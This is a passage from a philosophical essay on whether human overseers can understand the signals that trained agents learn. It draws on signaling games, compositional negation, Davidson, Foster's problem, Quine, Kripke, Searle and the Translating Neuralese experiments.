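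The same arrangement would help the machine. Suppose engineers add a sensor that lets the control unit detect whether the filter is blocked. The control unit can then respond to M1 by throttling if the filter is blocked and patching if it is clear, and respond to M2 by shutting down. The pair then does as well as it would with a third signal. An overseer could describe the decision to patch as an inference: there is a leak or a blocked filter, the filter isn't blocked, so there is a leak.

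Skyrms says that simple signaling networks can perform logical inference without conscious thought, although he puts "premises" and "conclusion" in quotation marks when he describes the receiver. He also discusses a game in which three senders observe the same state, each with an error rate of 10 percent, and a receiver that goes with the majority is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. This receiver is only weighing repeated evidence about one question. In the four-state game, each report excludes states that the other allows, so the two reports are much more like the premises of an argument.

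But a receiver can play the four-state game perfectly by memorizing four pairs of signals and the act that goes with each. It doesn't need to learn that red excludes S3 and S4, or anything else about red by itself. In ordinary rounds, it behaves the same as a receiver that works out which state is compatible with both reports. The game therefore shows that information from two senders can guide one act, but not that the receiver infers anything.

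### What happens when one part is unfamiliar

LaCroix changes one signal to show that the usual model of this game has a memorizing receiver. Suppose the second sender replaces blue with a new signal, white, in exactly the same states. The signals still carry the same information about the states, so red and white together identify S1. If the receiver understood the parts, it would know that red calls for act 1 or act 2, whatever white means. But the receiver in this model learns with a separate urn for each pair of signals. It has no experience with red and white together, so it chooses among all four acts at random.

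LaCroix concludes that joining signals together is not enough to make them compositional, that is, to make the meaning of the whole depend on the meanings of the parts and how they are combined. The signals are compositional for the senders, each of which reports its own part of the state, but the receiver treats every pair as a single unit. A person who knows what "the book" means but not "put down" can still tell that "put down the book" has something to do with the book, whereas LaCroix's receiver can't partly understand a pair in this way.

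In *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, Freeborn (2025) accepts this criticism of the standard model but traces the problem to how the receiver learns. Before the change, each pair of signals carries two bits of information about the act. Afterwards, half of the pairs contain white. If those pairs carry no information, the average falls from two bits to one. If the receiver still understands red and green, those pairs carry one bit each, and the average falls only to 1.5. In simulations, the standard receiver lost almost one bit, while two of Freeborn's alternative receivers lost almost half a bit.

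In one alternative, each individual signal has its own urn. The red urn comes to contain balls for acts 1 and 2, and the blue urn balls for acts 1 and 3. If the receiver combined the two urns and drew a ball, it would choose act 1 only half the time. Freeborn therefore adds a rule that strongly favors the act with the most support, so the receiver can choose act 1 reliably. When white replaces blue, the receiver can still use the contents of the red urn.

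Freeborn's other alternative learns about both the individual signals and the pairs. If it starts with equal weights for every act whenever the new signal, white, appears, it loses almost one bit, like the standard receiver. If it assumes that white is independent of what it already knows about red, it loses about half a bit. Both versions can learn the original game perfectly, so an overseer would have to introduce an unfamiliar signal to tell them apart.

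These results count against a general reading of LaCroix's conclusion. Syntax alone doesn't make signals compositional, but a receiver that learns from the parts can make the same signals compositional. Freeborn accepts the objection that his receivers still base the final act on the whole message, but he argues that how the receiver gets from the parts to the act is what matters.

This is also a reasonable minimum for inference. If red is a premise, the receiver should be able to use it in combinations it hasn't memorized. Freeborn's receivers can do this to some extent. It is harder to say whether they draw a conclusion. Each state has only one right act, so we can't distinguish concluding that the state is S1 from choosing act 1. An overseer could test this by giving the receiver a second task that also depends on the state. If learning to interpret a new pair in one task immediately improved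 performance in the other, this would be evidence that the receiver works out the state before choosing an act.

### Signals that depend on other signals

Some games include a step from one signal to another. In one of Skyrms's examples, a sender uses red and blue, but the receiver responds only to green and yellow. An intermediary learns to send yellow when it receives red and green when it receives blue. This resembles Sellars's word-to-word move, but the intermediary just passes on the same information in another code, so a step between signals is not enough for inference either.

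In Skyrms's model of dialogue, one agent faces one of two decisions and signals which. The other agent then chooses what to observe and replies. If the first agent needs to know whether the state is S1 or S2, the reply "blue" can mean that it is. If the first agent sent the other signal, "blue" can mean that the state is S1 or S3. To understand the reply, an overseer has to know which signal came before it.

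A receiver can also use a signal to work out what follows from something it already knows. *The evolution of inference* describes a game in which the receiver knows whether A is true but needs to know whether B is. A is sufficient for B in only some environments. The sender knows whether the current environment is one of them, but not whether A or B is true.

For example, suppose half of all rounds have a leak and the pump is on in half of the rounds, independently of leaks. The control unit can see the oil pressure, which is always low when the pump is off but is low when the pump is on if and only if there is a leak. By itself, a signal that the pump is on leaves the probability of a leak at one half. But if the pressure is low, the signal raises that probability from two thirds to 1. A table that lists only how the signal by itself changes the probability of a leak would assign the signal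 no content, even though the signal lets the control unit infer a leak from low pressure.

Zubek and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Schulz and colleagues with mobile robots. The robots first agreed on names for places where they met, and then on words for distances and directions, which they could use to name places that neither had visited. Such a name has no connection to observation until a robot explores the place, so until then the robots can use it only through its relations to other words. This use of words is much closer to what Sellars had in mind than M1 is, although the robots' maps and the rules of the games supply many of the relations.

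### Learning which symbol means "not"

Negation is a good test for the inferential view, because "not" doesn't name anything in the world. Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, studied agents that had to agree on a symbol for negation. Every state had an opposite, such as safety for danger, and there were too few symbols to name every state. To report danger, a sender could combine its negation symbol with the symbol for safety. A receiver that recognized the negation symbol would look up the act for safety and perform the opposite act.

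The agents played in populations of two or five, with either 8 or 16 states. Without negation, they could be right at most half of the time. At their best, agents that learned much as in the urn model averaged 84 to 94 percent correct, depending on the setting, and neural networks averaged 76 to 87 percent. However, the program gave the agents negation, the operation that turns a state into its opposite, and they only had to learn which symbol would trigger it.

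In a harder version, agents also chose whether to ignore the special symbol, treat it as an ordinary symbol or use it for negation. Peak average success ranged from 67 to 84 percent for the simpler learners and from 57 to 81 percent for the networks. The lowest of these figures are weak evidence of negation, because agents can do almost as well by treating every symbol as an ordinary name. With eight states and five symbols, that strategy can succeed 62.5 percent of the time, and groups of five networks averaged 63.8 percent. With sixteen states, the figures are 56.25 and 56.7 percent, although the best group reached 83.8 percent.

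Even where the agents clearly used the operation, it matched only part of what "not" means in English. The game doesn't require agents to treat a claim and its negation as incompatible, or the opposite of an opposite to be the original state, and no message contains two negations. In English, "not a leak" would normally leave open both a blocked filter and overheating, but in this game it would pick out exactly one state. Still, the symbol changes the meaning of other symbols in a systematic way, and an overseer who listed each message separately would miss this.

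### Can a trained agent misuse a signal?

Brandom's commitments and entitlements concern what people ought to say, which may differ from what they do say. It isn't clear whether similar norms apply to a trained agent or whether the agent can only miss a reward.

Misusing a signal is different from missing a reward in a particular round. The monitoring unit may correctly send M1 during a leak and earn nothing because the patch is defective. It may also send M1 by mistake when the machine is overheating and still earn 10 because the control unit malfunctions and shuts the machine down. Misuse also differs from departing from the rule that earns the most on average. If operators reward every shutdown, a monitoring unit that sends M2 during leaks follows that rule, but the engineers would say that it misuses M2. Past use alone doesn't determine what counts as misuse, since any finite record fits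 more than one rule.

Horwich doesn't think norms are part of what makes a word mean something. We ought to apply "red" only to red things because we have reasons to want true beliefs, but the regularity that gives the word its meaning is an ordinary fact about what people do. On this view, the two units could give M1 a meaning without being subject to any norm.

Sellars took an intermediate position. He thought that behavior could occur because of its place in a pattern even if the creature had no idea of the pattern. In his example, a bee makes each movement of its dance because natural selection favored the whole dance. In later work, he distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to chime on the quarter hour, but only the person who looks after it can act on that rule. Likewise, M1 ought not to go out when the machine is overheating,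 and if it does, the engineers have something to correct. That doesn't mean the monitoring unit has broken a rule it was trying to follow.

For Brandom, the participants themselves have to keep track of what each is committed and entitled to. The control unit could do something like this if it had its own sensor and a way to reply to the monitoring unit. If it received an M1 that conflicted with its sensor reading, it could request confirmation, and the monitoring unit could send more evidence or withdraw the signal. If the monitoring unit could do neither, the control unit could give less weight to that unit's later signals.

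Reward could probably teach the units to behave this way. A skeptic might object that they would still only be doing what had been rewarded, but children also learn to justify what they say partly through approval and correction. The skeptic would have to explain what else children need in order to understand norms, and why a trained agent couldn't acquire it.

### Taking part and knowing what follows

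On the use view, an overseer understands M1 if they could take part in the activity. They could stand in for the monitoring unit by sending M1 when there is a leak or a blocked filter, or for the control unit by patching when M1 arrives. This is an ability, so reciting the rules may not be enough. Someone who knows that M1 calls for patching but can't find the leak would be a poor replacement for the control unit. The overseer would also have to know what the activity is for, to tell a patch from another movement that happens to accompany it.

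On the inferential view, the overseer has to know what would justify M1, what conclusions it supports and what it excludes. In the version with the filter sensor, a leak or a blocked filter would justify M1. If the filter is also reported clear, M1 supports the conclusion that there is a leak. M1 is incompatible with M2. An overseer who knows this can work out what to do with an unfamiliar combination of signals, even if neither unit can.

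This knowledge can also mislead an overseer. After M1, they may reason that oil is probably dripping somewhere, and that if a technician finds no leak, the filter must be blocked. Both conclusions may be correct, but they come from the overseer's knowledge of machines and of English. The overseer would be wrong to expect the original control unit to stop patching once the technician reports no leak, because the unit responds only to M1.

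## Does a correct decoding table amount to grasping the meaning?

A tourist who has read in a phrase book that "sortie" means "exit" knows what the word means, even if they know no other French. It seems that an overseer could learn the meanings of a code in the same way, one row of a decoding table at a time. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The table pairs every signal with a description that the overseer understands.
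2. Every pairing is correct.
3. To know what a signal means is to know a correct pairing of this kind.

It follows that an overseer who knows the whole table knows what every signal means. For the leak-and-filter code, the table has only two rows, "leak or blocked filter" for M1 and "overheating" for M2. But an overseer can have a table without understanding its descriptions, and a description can fit every recorded use of a signal without giving its meaning. Philosophers also disagree about whether understanding consists in knowing facts.

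### A table in an unknown language

The philosopher Donald Davidson didn't think a translation was enough for understanding. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes his remark that translation is "a purely syntactic notion". A translation relates expressions to other expressions, and someone can know that the relation holds without knowing what any of them means. Ludwig (2018), in *Truth-theoretic Semantics and Its Limits*, makes the same objection to translation manuals, since a person can know what a manual states and understand neither language.

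Suppose a Finnish engineer compiled the decoding table, and the overseer can't read Finnish. The entry for M1 is "vuoto tai tukkeutunut suodatin". The overseer may trust the engineer with good reason, and so know that the entry is correct, but still have no idea what is wrong with the machine when M1 arrives.

Davidson's alternative was to use the description rather than mention it. The sentence "M1 translates as 'leak or blocked filter'" mentions English words, and a person could know that it is true without knowing English. The sentence "M1 means that there is a leak or a blocked filter" uses those words to state a condition of the machine. Anyone who knows what the second sentence states seems to know what M1 means.

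Ludwig argues that even the second sentence depends on a language that its reader already understands. If the meaning of a sentence is a proposition, an abstract object, we could name that object "Bob". "M1 means Bob" would then be true, but someone could fully understand it without learning anything useful about M1. "M1 means that there is a leak or a blocked filter" is helpful because the reader understands the words after "that" and knows that M1 means the same thing.

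The objection is limited because the argument for the decoding table applies only if the overseer already understands the descriptions, so the table doesn't have to provide that understanding. An overseer who reads English can combine that ability with an English table. The Finnish table isn't a counterexample, because the overseer in that case doesn't understand the descriptions.

The objection applies again if the overseer can read a description but doesn't understand it. Suppose the entry for a signal is "cavitation in the feed pump". An overseer who has never heard of cavitation, the formation of vapor bubbles in a liquid, can repeat the phrase and recognize it in a manual, but is not much better off than with the Finnish table. Someone who knows only that cavitation damages pumps understands a little more, perhaps enough to call a mechanic. The problem may be common with trained networks.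 In the paper that introduced the leak-and-filter payoffs, the states have numbers instead of names, and "state 1 or state 2" is a correct entry for M1. That entry is as uninformative as "Bob" to an overseer who doesn't know what the numbers stand for.

Some philosophers would still count such an entry as a complete statement of meaning. Soames (1992), in *Truth, Meaning, and Understanding*, thinks that a theory of meaning has to pair each sentence with the right proposition, but doesn't have to do so in a way that would teach anyone the language. He describes the proposition that someone loves Nixon as an ordered pair built from a property and a function. Even if this description is accurate, it wouldn't help a person who didn't understand the sentence "Someone loves Nixon". By this standard, a table of numbered states could record what the signals mean, but the overseer would have to come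 to understand them some other way.

According to Ludwig, we can explain a sentence either with words the hearer already understands or by describing its purpose in the activity it belongs to. An engineer could teach an overseer the signal M1 without any English equivalent, by showing them what triggers it and what the control unit does next.

### The person in the Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* describes a thought experiment that may seem to raise the same difficulty. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rulebook identifies the characters by their shapes and tells the person which characters to pass back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding,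 because a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does.

In the leak-and-filter game, the control unit is like the person in Searle's Chinese room. It responds to M1 by a fixed rule and has never observed a leak. Searle's argument counts against the claim that the unit understands M1 merely because it responds correctly. The overseer is more like someone outside the room who reads the answers. A decoding table only gives translations, which Searle's rulebook never does. With a Chinese-English dictionary, the person in the room could find out what the questions were about, and the example would no longer support Searle's conclusion.

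A human could still end up in the same position as the control unit. If the unit broke down, an operator could take its place, with instructions to press the left button on M1 and the right button on M2. An operator who didn't know what the buttons do could run the machine as well as before, but would know nothing about leaks. Some of Searle's critics replied that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. He answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and work without the room, and still not understand Chinese. Memorizing the button instructions wouldn't teach the operator about leaks either.

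### Foster's problem

An overseer who understands every description in a table may also have the wrong ones, even if each is true whenever its signal occurs. Philosophers know this difficulty from a debate about human languages. Davidson, in *Truth and Meaning* (1967), proposed that a theory of meaning for a language could take the form of a theory of truth. Such a theory has a finite list of axioms about words and ways of combining them, and from these one can derive a theorem for every sentence, such as:

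"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Davidson hoped that anyone who knew the right theory of this kind would know enough to understand the language. But "Schnee ist weiss" is also true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. He thought the theory's structure would exclude such results. To derive this one, a theory might have to say that "Schnee" refers to grass, and it would then give false results for other sentences about snow.

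In 1976, John Foster showed that this doesn't solve the problem, because one can add a condition instead of swapping one for another. Suppose that, in the theory, "weiss" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is white and grass is green. Every theorem about whiteness gains an extra clause but stays true, since grass is green. Someone could therefore know the whole theory and be wrong about what every sentence containing "weiss" means.

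Foster's second point was that knowing the right theory is not enough for understanding if one doesn't know that it gives meanings. Soames illustrates this with Maria, who knows that "Firenze è una bella città" is true in Italian if and only if Florence is a beautiful city. She also knows that arithmetic is incomplete, which is a theorem of mathematical logic. So for all she knows, the sentence means that Florence is a beautiful city and arithmetic is incomplete. If she is equally uncertain about every other sentence, she doesn't understand Italian, although she has no false beliefs about it.

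The same thing can happen with a learned code. In the version of the machine with a third signal, the monitoring unit sends M1 only for leaks. Suppose that every leak in training was on the left side of the machine, and that no other faults occurred there. "Leak" and "fault on the left side" were then true in exactly the same rounds, so a table with either description is correct for the entire record. If a leak later occurs on the right, an overseer whose table says "leak" will expect M1, and one whose table says "fault on the left side" won't. An overseer who happens to have written "leak" is in Maria's position if they know only that M1 has always gone out when there was a leak.

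### Replies to Foster

Davidson later required that the theorems be lawlike. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that even if snow had some other color, "Schnee ist weiss" would still be true if and only if snow were white. The theorem that mentions green grass could be false in such a world. The overseer therefore has reason to experiment. If an engineer makes a leak on the right side and the monitoring unit sends M1, the description "fault on the left side" is wrong. The overseer can learn more from one such test than from years of recording during which leaks occur only on the left.

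But Soames chose the incompleteness of arithmetic because it could not have been false. No experiment could separate "leak" from "leak, and arithmetic is incomplete". Whether this matters for M1 depends on the account of meaning. Informational content depends on how probable each state is, and the clause about arithmetic doesn't change which states the signal allows. The definitions of functional and propositional content also distinguish only between states. On all these accounts, the longer description gives the same content in an odd way, and it would never lead an overseer to expect the wrong fault. The added clause would matter if M1 expressed a thought composed of concepts, since the monitoring unit has no concept of arithmetic, though it probably has no concept of a leak either.

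Davidson also replied that an interpreter must know that the theory meets the right constraints. Soames argues that this is not enough. Suppose Maria learns that her theory includes, for each Italian sentence, a theorem that translates it. The theory also entails many theorems that don't, such as the one that mentions arithmetic, and she hasn't learned which theorems are the translations. The usual solution is to accept only the theorem that follows directly from the axioms for the words in the sentence, without extra steps from logic or mathematics. Ludwig therefore requires an interpreter to know the rules for deriving these theorems, and to know that each axiom uses an expression with the same meaning as the one it describes.

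A simple decoding table avoids Soames's difficulty because it has one entry for each signal. The overseer only has to know whether the entries state what the signals mean or just when they occur. Soames also points out that once we know that a theory's theorems translate, we no longer need the notion of truth. We could replace "is true" with "is false" in every theorem and still read off the same meanings. We need only a list of sentences with their translations, and the knowledge that it is such a list. This strengthens the case for the decoding table, at least for codes with few signals, but the knowledge that its entries give meanings has to come from outside the table.

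For Davidson, it comes from the evidence. He imagined a "radical interpreter" who works out a theory of truth for an unknown language from the circumstances in which its speakers hold sentences true. In *Meaning and Truth-Conditions*, Heck finds no argument in Davidson that this evidence would rule out the clause about arithmetic. The evidence would do so only if it also determined everything the speakers believe and intend, which Heck thinks is implausible. That assumption is more plausible for the monitoring unit, since a complete description of when it sends each signal probably leaves out no beliefs.

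Heck's own solution is that speakers use some of what they know in a special way. Suppose Fred says "Bedrock is cold" to Barney. Both know that this sentence is true if and only if Bedrock is cold. Since they also know that water is wet, they know that the sentence is true if and only if Bedrock is cold and water is wet. But Fred chooses the sentence because he expects Barney to interpret it using the first piece of knowledge and not the second. According to Heck, that is why the first gives the sentence's meaning. Heck admits to not yet having a full account of what it is to use knowledge in this way.

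The monitoring unit has no expectations about its receiver, so we can't directly use Heck's solution to determine what M1 means. But the idea that a description has to help produce the signal can still apply to a network. If the network computes M1 from the oil pressure and not from the location, "leak" is a much better entry than "fault on the left side". An overseer could check this by examining the network, or by changing the pressure and the location separately.

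Heck also explains why it matters which description is right. Suppose Barney knows that Fred's sentence is true if and only if Bedrock is cold, but doesn't know what the sentence means. If Bedrock happens to be cold if and only if it is broke, Fred might be saying that it is broke. Barney trusts Fred about the weather but not about the town's finances, so he can't tell whether to believe him. The overseer needs to know what M1 means for a similar reason. A dirty camera on the left side of the machine would make M1 unreliable if it reports what the camera sees, but not if it reports a fall in oil pressure.

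Heck discusses James Higginbotham's proposal that to know what a sentence means is to know its truth condition and to know that competence requires this knowledge and no more. Competence in Italian, for example, doesn't require knowing about arithmetic. The proposal fits the leak-and-filter code badly, because the control unit responds to M1 as well as the code allows without knowing any description of it.

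*Fostering Liars* argues that Foster's problem is fatal to theories like Davidson's when combined with a second problem, which arises because human languages can use the word "true" to form sentences that deny their own truth. A code as simple as M1 and M2 has no signal for "true", so an overseer faces only Foster's problem.

### Rabbits and their parts

An overseer can test whether M1 means "leak" or "fault on the left side" because in some circumstances only one of the descriptions is true. W. V. Quine thought that a translator would also face alternatives that no observation could distinguish. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits too, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts, and anyone who points at the rabbit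 also points at a part of it. Asking the speakers whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't rule out the second translation, because the linguist could translate their word for "same" as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

For the M1 that reports only leaks, an overseer could similarly write either "The machine is leaking" or "A part of the machine is leaking" in the table and be right about the machine in every case. Nothing in the signal corresponds to the difference between these entries, since M1 has no component that could refer to the machine or to one of its parts. The overseer has to choose between them only because English grammar requires the overseer to say *what* is leaking.

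The difficulty seems more serious when messages have parts. Williams's *Permutations and Foster Problems* describes an argument, partly due to Quine, that one can reassign what every name refers to without changing when any sentence is true. For example, if each city is paired with a twin, "London" refers to London's twin, and "is burning" applies to the twins of burning cities, then "London is burning" is still true exactly when London is burning. Suppose a machine has just two components, a pump and a valve, connected to each other. Each of the sender's messages consists of one symbol for a component and one for its condition.

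| Symbol | Ordinary table | Deviant table |
|---|---|---|
| A | The pump | The valve |
| B | The valve | The pump |
| C | Is leaking | Is connected to a component that is leaking |

The message AC means that the pump is leaking by the ordinary table, and that the valve is connected to a leaking component by the deviant table. Both readings are true in the same circumstances, so an overseer who reads only complete messages can use either table. If engineers add a symbol D and announce that it means "is hot", the two tables give different readings of AD, and the overseer can heat the pump to see which is right. Someone determined to keep the deviant table could still reinterpret D as "is connected to a hot component", just as Quine's linguist could reinterpret "same".

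Davidson accepted that there is no fact about what a name refers to, but thought Foster's problem could be solved. Williams argues that this is inconsistent because the two problems are the same. In both cases, we have to say what evidence a correct theory must match. If a theory only has to match the circumstances in which each message is true, the deviant table passes, and so does a table with an irrelevant clause about arithmetic. If it has to yield the sentence "The pump is leaking" directly, both tables fail, but then we need a reason to prefer that sentence to others true in the same circumstances.

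### Signals in situations that never occurred

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a related problem about new cases. In its example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that they should have said 5, because by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All their past calculations fit both functions. The skeptic claims that nothing about the person, including their dispositions, makes it true that they meant addition.

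Suppose the monitoring unit sent M2 at every temperature above 90 degrees in training, and the temperature never went above 150. Both "above 90 degrees" and "between 90 and 150 degrees" fit the record. If the overseer only wants to know what the unit will do at 160 degrees, they have a simpler question than Kripke's skeptic. The network's weights determine the answer, so the overseer can give the network a reading of 160 and see what it sends.

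If the unit then sends M1 at 160 degrees, the test shows that "above 90 degrees" would have misled the overseer. It doesn't show whether the unit made a mistake or whether M2 never applied to temperatures that high. Kripke objects to explaining meaning by dispositions because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and his objection applies to networks too. The training reward might provide a standard, but a reward that engineers applied only up to 150 degrees can also be extended in more than one way, unless they wrote it as an explicit rule that covers higher temperatures. Functional content depends on which states have helped to keep the signal in use, so it doesn't settle the matter until we decide whether 160 degrees is the same state as 120.

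The claim that every pairing in the table is correct may mean that each description fits the cases so far, that it will fit new ones, or that it states what the signal ought to be used for. A record of past cases can establish the first, and experiments can support the second. Establishing the third requires an account of what makes a use of the signal correct.

### Looking up every signal

Suppose an overseer has a good table, understands every description and knows that the entries give meanings, but has to look up each signal on a printed card. Whether they understand the code depends partly on whether understanding is a kind of knowledge or a kind of ability.

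Heck takes understanding to be a kind of knowledge. On this view, to understand an utterance is to be consciously aware of what it means, and we depend on this awareness to interpret other people. Before consulting the card, the overseer doesn't understand this M1, even though the card is in their pocket. Afterward they know that it reports a leak or a blocked filter, so they understand it, even though they were slow to look it up.

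Johnson and Lepore (2004) distinguish between what a speaker knows, the speaker's state of knowing it, and the physical state that realizes this knowledge. The card lists what a competent reader of the code would know. Someone who carries the card has access to that information but doesn't know it yet, while someone who has memorized the card does.

Michael Dummett insisted that knowledge of a language must show itself in what a speaker can do. *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* observes that Davidson could accept this, and that the hard question is what counts as showing it. On this reading, Dummett takes knowing a sentence's truth condition to be the ability to observe that the condition is met. To understand M1, an overseer would then have to be able to tell whether the machine has a leak or a blocked filter, for instance by opening it up. An overseer who knew the card by heart but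 couldn't recognize a blocked filter would fail this test, while an experienced mechanic who had to consult the card might pass.

This doesn't make understanding purely practical. Dummett borrowed a joke from P. G. Wodehouse in which someone asked whether they can speak Spanish replies that they don't know, because they have never tried. That reply would make sense for swimming, since a person might get into the water and find that they can swim. But speaking Spanish requires having learned something. Likewise, an overseer who has never seen a table, a record or the machine couldn't simply discover that they can read M1.

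In a 1981 paper, Gareth Evans connected knowledge with ability in a different way. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of the language has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has an axiom for each word and a rule for combining them. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, but Evans argued that they describe different speakers. If a speaker tacitly knows the second theory, a single disposition underlies their understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name, so the speaker may gain or lose understanding of all ten together.

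The difference matters when people oversee a code with two-symbol messages. One overseer has a table of a hundred messages, and another has twenty entries for symbols and a rule for combining them. At first, they read every message the same way. If retraining swaps the symbols for "pump" and "valve", the first overseer has to correct twenty entries and the second only two. If the sender has used only 60 of the messages so far, the first overseer's table may have blanks where the second can work out the meaning. Ludwig also objects that translation manuals need not reveal the structure of either language, and a list of whole messages has this defect.

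Dean Pettit argued in a 2002 paper that understanding doesn't require knowledge. In the kind of case he describes, a traveler asks a stranger what a German word means and gets the right answer, but only by luck. The traveler doesn't know what the word means, because a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Yet they seem to understand the word, and would interpret and use it correctly. This suggests that an overseer could understand M1 in a learned code from a table that someone had filled in with lucky guesses.

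Defenders of the knowledge view could deny that the traveler understands, or weaken their requirement from knowledge to true belief. Heck similarly doesn't specify whether a speaker's attitude to the truth condition of their own words has to be knowledge, belief or something else. But even if Pettit is right about understanding, an overseer shouldn't rely on lucky guesses. An overseer who guessed the table would have no reason to trust it until they had checked it, and no method for repairing it if the code changed.

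Part of the disagreement about the card disappears if we separate understanding a single transmission from competence with the whole code. An overseer who looks up M1 can understand that transmission and still lack the competence of a more practiced colleague. Which of these matters depends on the job. An overseer reviewing yesterday's signals can take as long as they like over the card, but one who has to stop the machine within a second of M2 needs to respond without it. For that job, a trained reflex may be more useful than a correct description.

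### When a table is enough

For some codes, an overseer needs only a table to know what the signals mean. The original leak-and-filter code has only two signals, and the monitoring unit never combines them, so a two-row table leaves nothing out. A table of whole messages isn't enough for a sender like the one in Capone's grid experiment, which has far more possible messages than anyone could list. The overseer then needs a way to interpret messages they haven't seen before.

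Each signal also has to mean the same thing every time it is used. *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* argues that translation can't replace a theory of meaning, and that words whose reference depends on context pose a problem in principle for approaches that rely on translation. Suppose several machines use the same signal, each to report that its own filter is blocked. The translation "My filter is blocked" would be about the overseer's filter if the overseer said it. The table needs a rule instead, such as "The filter of the machine that sent this signal is blocked". Ludwig's theory treats the French word "je" in the same way, with an axiom that it refers to whoever is speaking. A table with such rules can handle context as long as the overseer knows which features of the context matter.

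The agents and their environment must also stay stable, because a change in either can make a correct entry wrong. When that happens, the overseer needs the evidence used to compile the table, or a way to collect more.

Finally, whether the table gives a signal's meaning depends on what meaning is. The informational and functional accounts of content disagree only about what to write in the table. The row for M1 can give the probabilities of the three states, which are its informational content, or "leak" alone, which is its functional content under the original payoffs. On Grice's account, the overseer would still have to work out what a sender intended on each occasion. On Brandom's, a short description is enough only if the signal plays the same role in reasoning as the English words, and M1 has no such role in the original machine.

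## What translation and coordination experiments show

Filling in a decoding table requires deciding what a good translation preserves. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, seem to have been the first to make this choice explicit for codes that neural networks learn. They wanted to translate the agents' signals, each a list of 64 numbers, into short English phrases. Translation systems usually learn from texts that exist in both languages, but nobody speaks both English and a learned code. People can play the same games as the agents, but a person and an agent in the same state may communicate different things. Andreas and colleagues therefore compared signals and phrases by their effects on a receiver.

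### Translating by belief or by act

A signal can be translated by belief or by act, pairing it with the phrase whose effect on a receiver is most similar to the signal's own. Translation by belief compares the probabilities the receiver assigns to the sender's states, and translation by act compares the receiver's behavior. These criteria correspond roughly to the state and act columns of the table for M1 and M2.

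Andreas and colleagues give an example in which the criteria pick opposite words. One language has a name for each of three shapes, including "hexagon". The other has only two words, "few" for a shape with few sides and "many" for the hexagon and another many-sided shape. The sender knows which shape is the target, and the receiver must pull one lever if the target is large and another if it is small. The hexagon and the few-sided shape are large, and the other many-sided shape is small.

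"Hexagon" translates as "many" when the translation is based on belief, because "many" leaves the receiver with even odds between the hexagon and the small shape, while "few" would make the receiver certain of the wrong shape. But only "few" guarantees the right lever, so a translator who goes by action has to choose "few" and mislead the receiver about the shape.

The two criteria can also rank translations of M1 differently. Suppose the machine's technicians use only the terms "leak", "blocked filter" and "overheating", and they patch in response to "leak" and throttle in response to "blocked filter". "Leak" and "blocked filter" are equally good translations of M1 by belief, since each picks out one of two states that M1 leaves equally likely, but "leak" is better by act, because M1 leads to patching. If the technicians also use the phrase "leak or blocked filter", it matches M1 on both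 criteria, since patching is the best response when the two states are equally likely.

Andreas and colleagues chose translation by belief because they wanted people to form true beliefs about a system as well as cooperate with it. A receiver often has information of its own, so they compare a signal m and a phrase w in many contexts, where a context c is whatever the receiver can already observe:

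d(m, w) = E_c [ KL( P(S | m, c) ‖ P(S | w, c) ) ]

Here P(S | m, c) gives the probabilities of the sender's states once a receiver in context c gets m. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and E_c is an average over the contexts in which the signal is likely to occur. The distance d is zero if the signal and the phrase lead to the same beliefs in all of these contexts. The best translation is the phrase with the smallest distance. Because both sets of probabilities start from the same prior, a phrase with zero distance would also match perfectly if content consisted of changes in probability, as in Skyrms's measure.

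The more common method picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the signal occurs. If the technicians mostly just say "fault", this method translates both M1 and M2 as "fault". Belief matching avoids this because a receiver who hears "fault" can't tell which of the three states has occurred. It can find a more informative phrase, even one that people rarely use.

Andreas and colleagues also prove that translation by belief limits how much reward is lost, as long as the receiver always chooses the best act given its beliefs. But the limit is useful only if the human language has a phrase close in meaning to the signal. In the shapes example, "many" is the closest word to "hexagon", and a receiver who hears it may still pull the wrong lever.

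### How well translation by belief worked

Andreas and colleagues tested their method on three games. In one, the sender had to indicate one of two colors, and in another, one of two bird photographs. In the third, two drivers who couldn't see each other had to reach their destinations without colliding. A listener read each translated signal and guessed which of two states the sender had been in, so random guessing would score 0.50.

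| Game | Ordinary translation | Translation by belief | People's own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Birds | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Translation by belief did better in all three games. In the color game, the listener did slightly better with translated signals than with people's words, so the agents had probably found a more effective way to distinguish colors. In the driving game, the listener's improvement over guessing was only about a quarter as large with translations as with people's messages.

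The listener in these tests was a simple statistical model of a person. It agreed with real people's judgments 83 percent of the time on colors and 77 percent on birds and driving. If it agreed with them just as often on translated signals, real people could have scored anywhere from 0.69 to 0.97 on colors, depending on whether the disagreements fell on cases the model got right or wrong. The results are therefore only indirect evidence that an overseer would understand the translations.

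Andreas and colleagues also tested behavior in the driving game by replaying a person's recorded moves and giving an agent translations of that person's messages. The average reward was 1.54 with translation by belief, 1.49 with ordinary translation and 1.35 with random translations. But the completion rate was 0.67 with either of the first two methods and 0.64 with random translations. Since random translations lowered the completion rate so little, this game is a weak test of how well the agent understood the messages.

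### Two agents with opposite codes

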